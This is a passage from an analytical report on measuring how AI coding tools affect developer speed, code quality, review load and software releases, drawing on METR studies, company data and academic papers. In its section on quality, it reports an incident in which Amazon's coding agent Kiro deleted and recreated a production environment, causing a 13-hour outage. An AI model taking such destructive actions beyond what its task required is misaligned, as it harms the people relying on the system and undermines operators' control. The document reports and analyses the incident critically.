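Both later intervals include 100 minutes, so the data are compatible with AI making no difference. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger than these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and those with the highest hopes for AI were probably the most likely to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

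Suppose a developer has two tasks. One takes two hours with or without AI. The other takes two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand, and one participant told METR he avoided submitting tasks like this. If the developer submits both tasks, AI cuts the average time from 11 hours to two, but if he submits only the first, AI seems to save no time.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

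METR believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much. Developers held some tasks back because they expected AI to save a lot of time on them, but this doesn't settle how large the speedup was, because such expectations had been badly wrong in the first trial.

### Measuring without an AI-free group

METR has since tried cheaper methods. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 records of work that seven staff members did with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same tasks by hand. Depending on the staff member, the estimate was 1.5 to 13 times the time they had actually spent.

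The researcher treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose AI for tasks that suit it and also use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample, such skippable work made up about 47% of one staff member's estimated hours. The rest of the working day also dilutes the gain. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall. Several staff members' estimates of their own speed-up were lower than the AI model's, so self-reports are not always the most optimistic measure.

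Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. It asked separately about their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. If the threefold speed applied to a whole 40-hour week, AI would save 80 hours, or 20 times DX's average. The sample explains some of that difference, since half the respondents regularly used Claude Code and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

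METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans weakly toward thinking this is because they had learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

In November 2026, METR avoided the problem of refusals by giving every participant AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since nobody worked without AI, this measures the newer model's advantage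 over the older one, not how much time either saves over working by hand. The task also had an unusually clear goal, because anyone can time a script, whereas much of an engineer's work is harder to score.

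## Company data on speed, quality and value

A software company already has years of records of what it merged, released and had to repair, whereas METR had to set up experiments. In their article on 18 companies, Orosz and Tacho explain how to look for AI's effect in those records. A company first takes a baseline, ideally from before its developers had AI. It then compares developers grouped by how much they use AI, and pairs every measure of speed with a measure of quality. Tacho also advises companies to start with a question or prediction, because the data alone won't show AI's effect.

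One of her main examples is Dropbox, where 90% of engineers used AI tools at least weekly in 2025, compared with an industry average she put at about 50%. Dropbox engineers who used AI regularly merged 20% more pull requests a week and had a lower change failure rate. At Webflow, a website-building company, the gap between AI users and non-users was also about 20%.

Tacho notes that the 18 companies, almost all of them DX customers, had already invested heavily in measuring productivity, which gave them good baselines. Companies that invest this much in measurement may also introduce AI more carefully than most, so their results may be better than average.

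### What AI users did before they had AI

A selection effect probably inflated Uber's figures and could inflate these too. In an invented example, two equally large groups of developers work at a company without AI tools. The first group merges 115 PRs a month and the second merges 100. A year later, the first group uses AI and merges 120 a month, while the second doesn't and still merges 100. The gap is now 20%, but the AI users have improved by only about 4% (120 / 115 = 1.043). If they had started 25% ahead, the same 20% gap would mean they had slowed down.

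Tacho argues that most engineering decisions need only as much precision as hanging curtains, where being off by a millimeter doesn't matter. That is fair for small random errors, but a selection effect that inflates a figure from 4% to 20% could easily change a decision about a large AI budget.

In *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, Stray and colleagues (2025) studied two years of code changes at NAV IT, the technology department of Norway's welfare agency. The 25 developers who used Copilot were more active than the 14 who didn't, but they had also been more active before they started using it. Their activity did not rise significantly afterward, although a study of 39 people could easily miss a modest gain.

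*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger head start for early adopters at a mid-sized software company. The company's CTO had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged PRs within a year. Before they used AI, the early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more PRs than other developers. In a plain comparison of users and non-users, that difference would have looked like an effect of AI.

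He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's PR throughput with their own before AI. They used the developer's co-workers whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. PR throughput rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the gain grew with use, reaching 46% by April 2026. Over the same period, average PR throughput per developer rose by 109%. Some of the remaining increase may also come from AI, since everyone got better models at once, but the data can't show how much. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and his colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

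*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, with themselves from week to week. The engineers completed 40.5% more PRs in their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks without it, for the same amount of coding time. This method controls for lasting differences between engineers, but they may still use Copilot most in weeks when the work suits it.

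These results make a 20% gain at Dropbox believable, even though a comparison of users with non-users can't establish it. The comparison is weaker still because 90% of Dropbox's engineers use AI every week, and the remaining 10% may be unusual in other ways, such as rarely writing code. AI may also not be the cause of the lower change failure rate, since teams with good automated tests may have been the quickest to adopt it.

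### Orosz's argument about quality

In March 2026, Orosz objected that discussions of AI's benefits, including Uber's account of its power users, focus on output and leave out quality. He saw signs that software quality was dropping overall, including at Anthropic and Amazon.

The first example was a bug on Claude's website. The page showed its text box before it finished loading the user's subscription details. When the details arrived about a second later, the box reset and erased whatever the user had typed. Orosz wrote that this happened to every paying customer on every visit. He complained publicly, and Anthropic had fixed the bug three days later.

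The bug was real, but Orosz was guessing when he linked it to AI. Claude Code generates around 80% of Anthropic's code, so he assumed that it had also written a good part of the website. He didn't show that it had written the faulty part, and developers made timing mistakes like this long before AI. His stronger point is that nobody at Anthropic had caught such an obvious fault.

For Amazon, Orosz relied on the Financial Times, which had seen a briefing note about outages in the retail business. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve changes they had made with AI. The newspaper also reported that a cost calculator in Amazon's cloud division was down for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it deleted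 and recreated the environment the calculator ran in.

Orosz claimed more than this evidence supports when he described the retail outages as "caused by its own AI agents". The briefing note named AI as one factor among others, and the clearest case of an agent causing an outage came from a different division.

Orosz still held the engineer responsible for the December outage. He wrote that nobody would blame his text editor if he deleted two lines of code and crashed a server, and that an engineer who gives an agent too much freedom is in the same position. He also acknowledged that agents can do damage in ways developers don't expect, and that companies like Amazon push their staff to use agents as much as possible. An outage like this is therefore evidence about permissions and incentives as well as AI.

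A few incidents can't show that quality has fallen across the industry. That would take counts of both failures and releases from before and after AI. A company that releases twice as many changes at the same failure rate will have twice as many outages. Customers would notice the extra outages, so both the failure rate and the total matter.

Orosz conceded that speed with adequate quality can make good business sense. Anthropic built Claude Cowork, an AI tool for office work, in ten days, and Microsoft needed two to three months to launch a response. Anthropic could fix flaws later and still be months ahead. The same failure rate would hurt Amazon's cloud business more, because it sells reliability. By June, Orosz (2026) was arguing in *Ideas* for slowing down. Developers were producing at least twice as much code as six months earlier, which he called a problem for quality, reliability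 and technical debt (shortcuts in code that make later changes harder).

### Twice the incidents, or half

DX's data show no single trend in quality across many organizations. According to Orosz's report of her February 2026 keynote, Tacho said that some organizations were having twice as many customer-facing incidents while others had 50% fewer. She explained this by calling AI a multiplier. She said organizations that already worked well were releasing faster and with fewer faults, while dysfunctional ones were becoming "dysfunctional faster".

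Her explanation is plausible, but chance could produce a similar spread. Suppose an organization averages four incidents a quarter, they happen at random, and nothing about its software changes. There is about a 22% chance that incidents will at least double from one quarter to the next, and about a 22% chance that they will fall by at least half. Organizations with hundreds of incidents would vary much less. Orosz doesn't report the number of incidents or how many organizations were in each group.

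To test the idea, DX would have to rate organizations before they adopt AI, using something other than incidents, such as the quality of their automated tests. If it decided which organizations were healthy after seeing their incidents, no result could contradict the idea. DX would then need to check whether the highly rated organizations improved and the others got worse, compared with similar organizations that adopted AI later.

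Some evidence suggests that a team's own practices matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that after coding agents arrived, quality fell less among teams that store configuration files for AI tools alongside their code. But these teams may be more careful in general, so this could be another selection effect.

DX's report for the second quarter of 2026 adds data on change failure rates. Reock found that some companies' rates had risen or fallen by as much as three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. A change that large would take a company from the benchmark to 7% or 1%. Reock noted that these rates had swung widely before AI, and argued that AI had made the swings larger. DX had no control group, so it couldn't separate AI's effect from that of other changes.

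PR size nearly doubled, which also makes failure rates harder to compare over time, because each PR now contains more code that can go wrong. Developers found code 3.8% easier to understand and modify, but their confidence that a change wouldn't break anything fell by 6.1%. DX's complexity-weighted measure of PR throughput rose by 37%, while the share of time spent on new features rose only from about 57% to 58%.

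### Code review as a bottleneck

If developers produce more code without delivering more features, the work may be getting stuck at a later step. Uma Namasivayam of Dropbox told DX that there were early signs companies couldn't absorb three times as much code. Dropbox now has agents estimate the risk of each change to help its reviewers.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for the bottleneck at 718 firms. Their data came from Jellyfish, which, like DX, sells tools for analyzing engineering work. The data covered about 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes at firms that adopted it later or not at all. This works if the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this is likely, because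 much of the difference in timing comes from how long security and legal approvals take.

After firms adopted AI agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted completed tasks and projects in Jira, a program for tracking work. Neither rose significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%, though not a smaller one. A machine-learning estimate of how long each task should take showed no change, which suggests that the tasks hadn't become bigger and hidden extra output.

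Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The revisions suggest that the quality of the submitted code is part of the problem, along with its volume. In an article about an earlier version of the paper, Jellyfish had said that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. Both can be true if reviewers catch the extra faults before release.

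The company that He and colleagues studied dealt with its bottleneck partly through more human review but mostly through automated review. It produced 3.1 times as many PRs with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The table shows how review changed between early 2025 and April 2026.

| Share of PRs with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
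| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of PRs that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain, and developers may take years to discover such problems. Tacho had already written in 2025 that nobody yet had the long-term data to rule out harm to maintainability.

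Automated review may not make the work easier for the people who are still responsible for the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of one multinational company, found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up. They also worried about relying on it too much.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, from writing code to releasing software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids a comparison group with many developers who use AI privately. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that complete code as the developer types and for agents that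 work alongside the developer.

| Measure | Code completion | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| PRs opened | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

AI's wordiness may inflate the count of lines, but it can't easily explain why PRs rise by 65% and releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work, such as review, that each later stage still requires. They fitted a formula to the code-completion results to estimate how much of a gain passes from one stage to the next. If one stage's output is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

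(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles, output at the next stage grows by 43% and at the one after that by 25%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized, and it underestimates how much agents increase the number of files, commits and PRs, probably because agents help with those stages directly. The later stages could therefore become less of a bottleneck as AI does more of that work.

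The percentages in the table are larger than a company should expect. They average each developer's percentage change, so occasional coders count as much as full-time engineers. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although their combined output rises by only 11%. Among the most active quarter of developers, agents raised commits by 62%, compared with 217% among the least active.

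People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that commits rose by a lasting 23%. That is far below the 109% for agents, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the gain. The effect on releases is less certain, because it was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's agent.

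Counting releases only measures output, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new software. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and among Chrome browser extensions, but had changed little on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. A growing share failed to find even a modest audience, either because they weren't very good or because people need time to discover them. These figures leave out software that companies build for themselves and improvements to apps that people already use.
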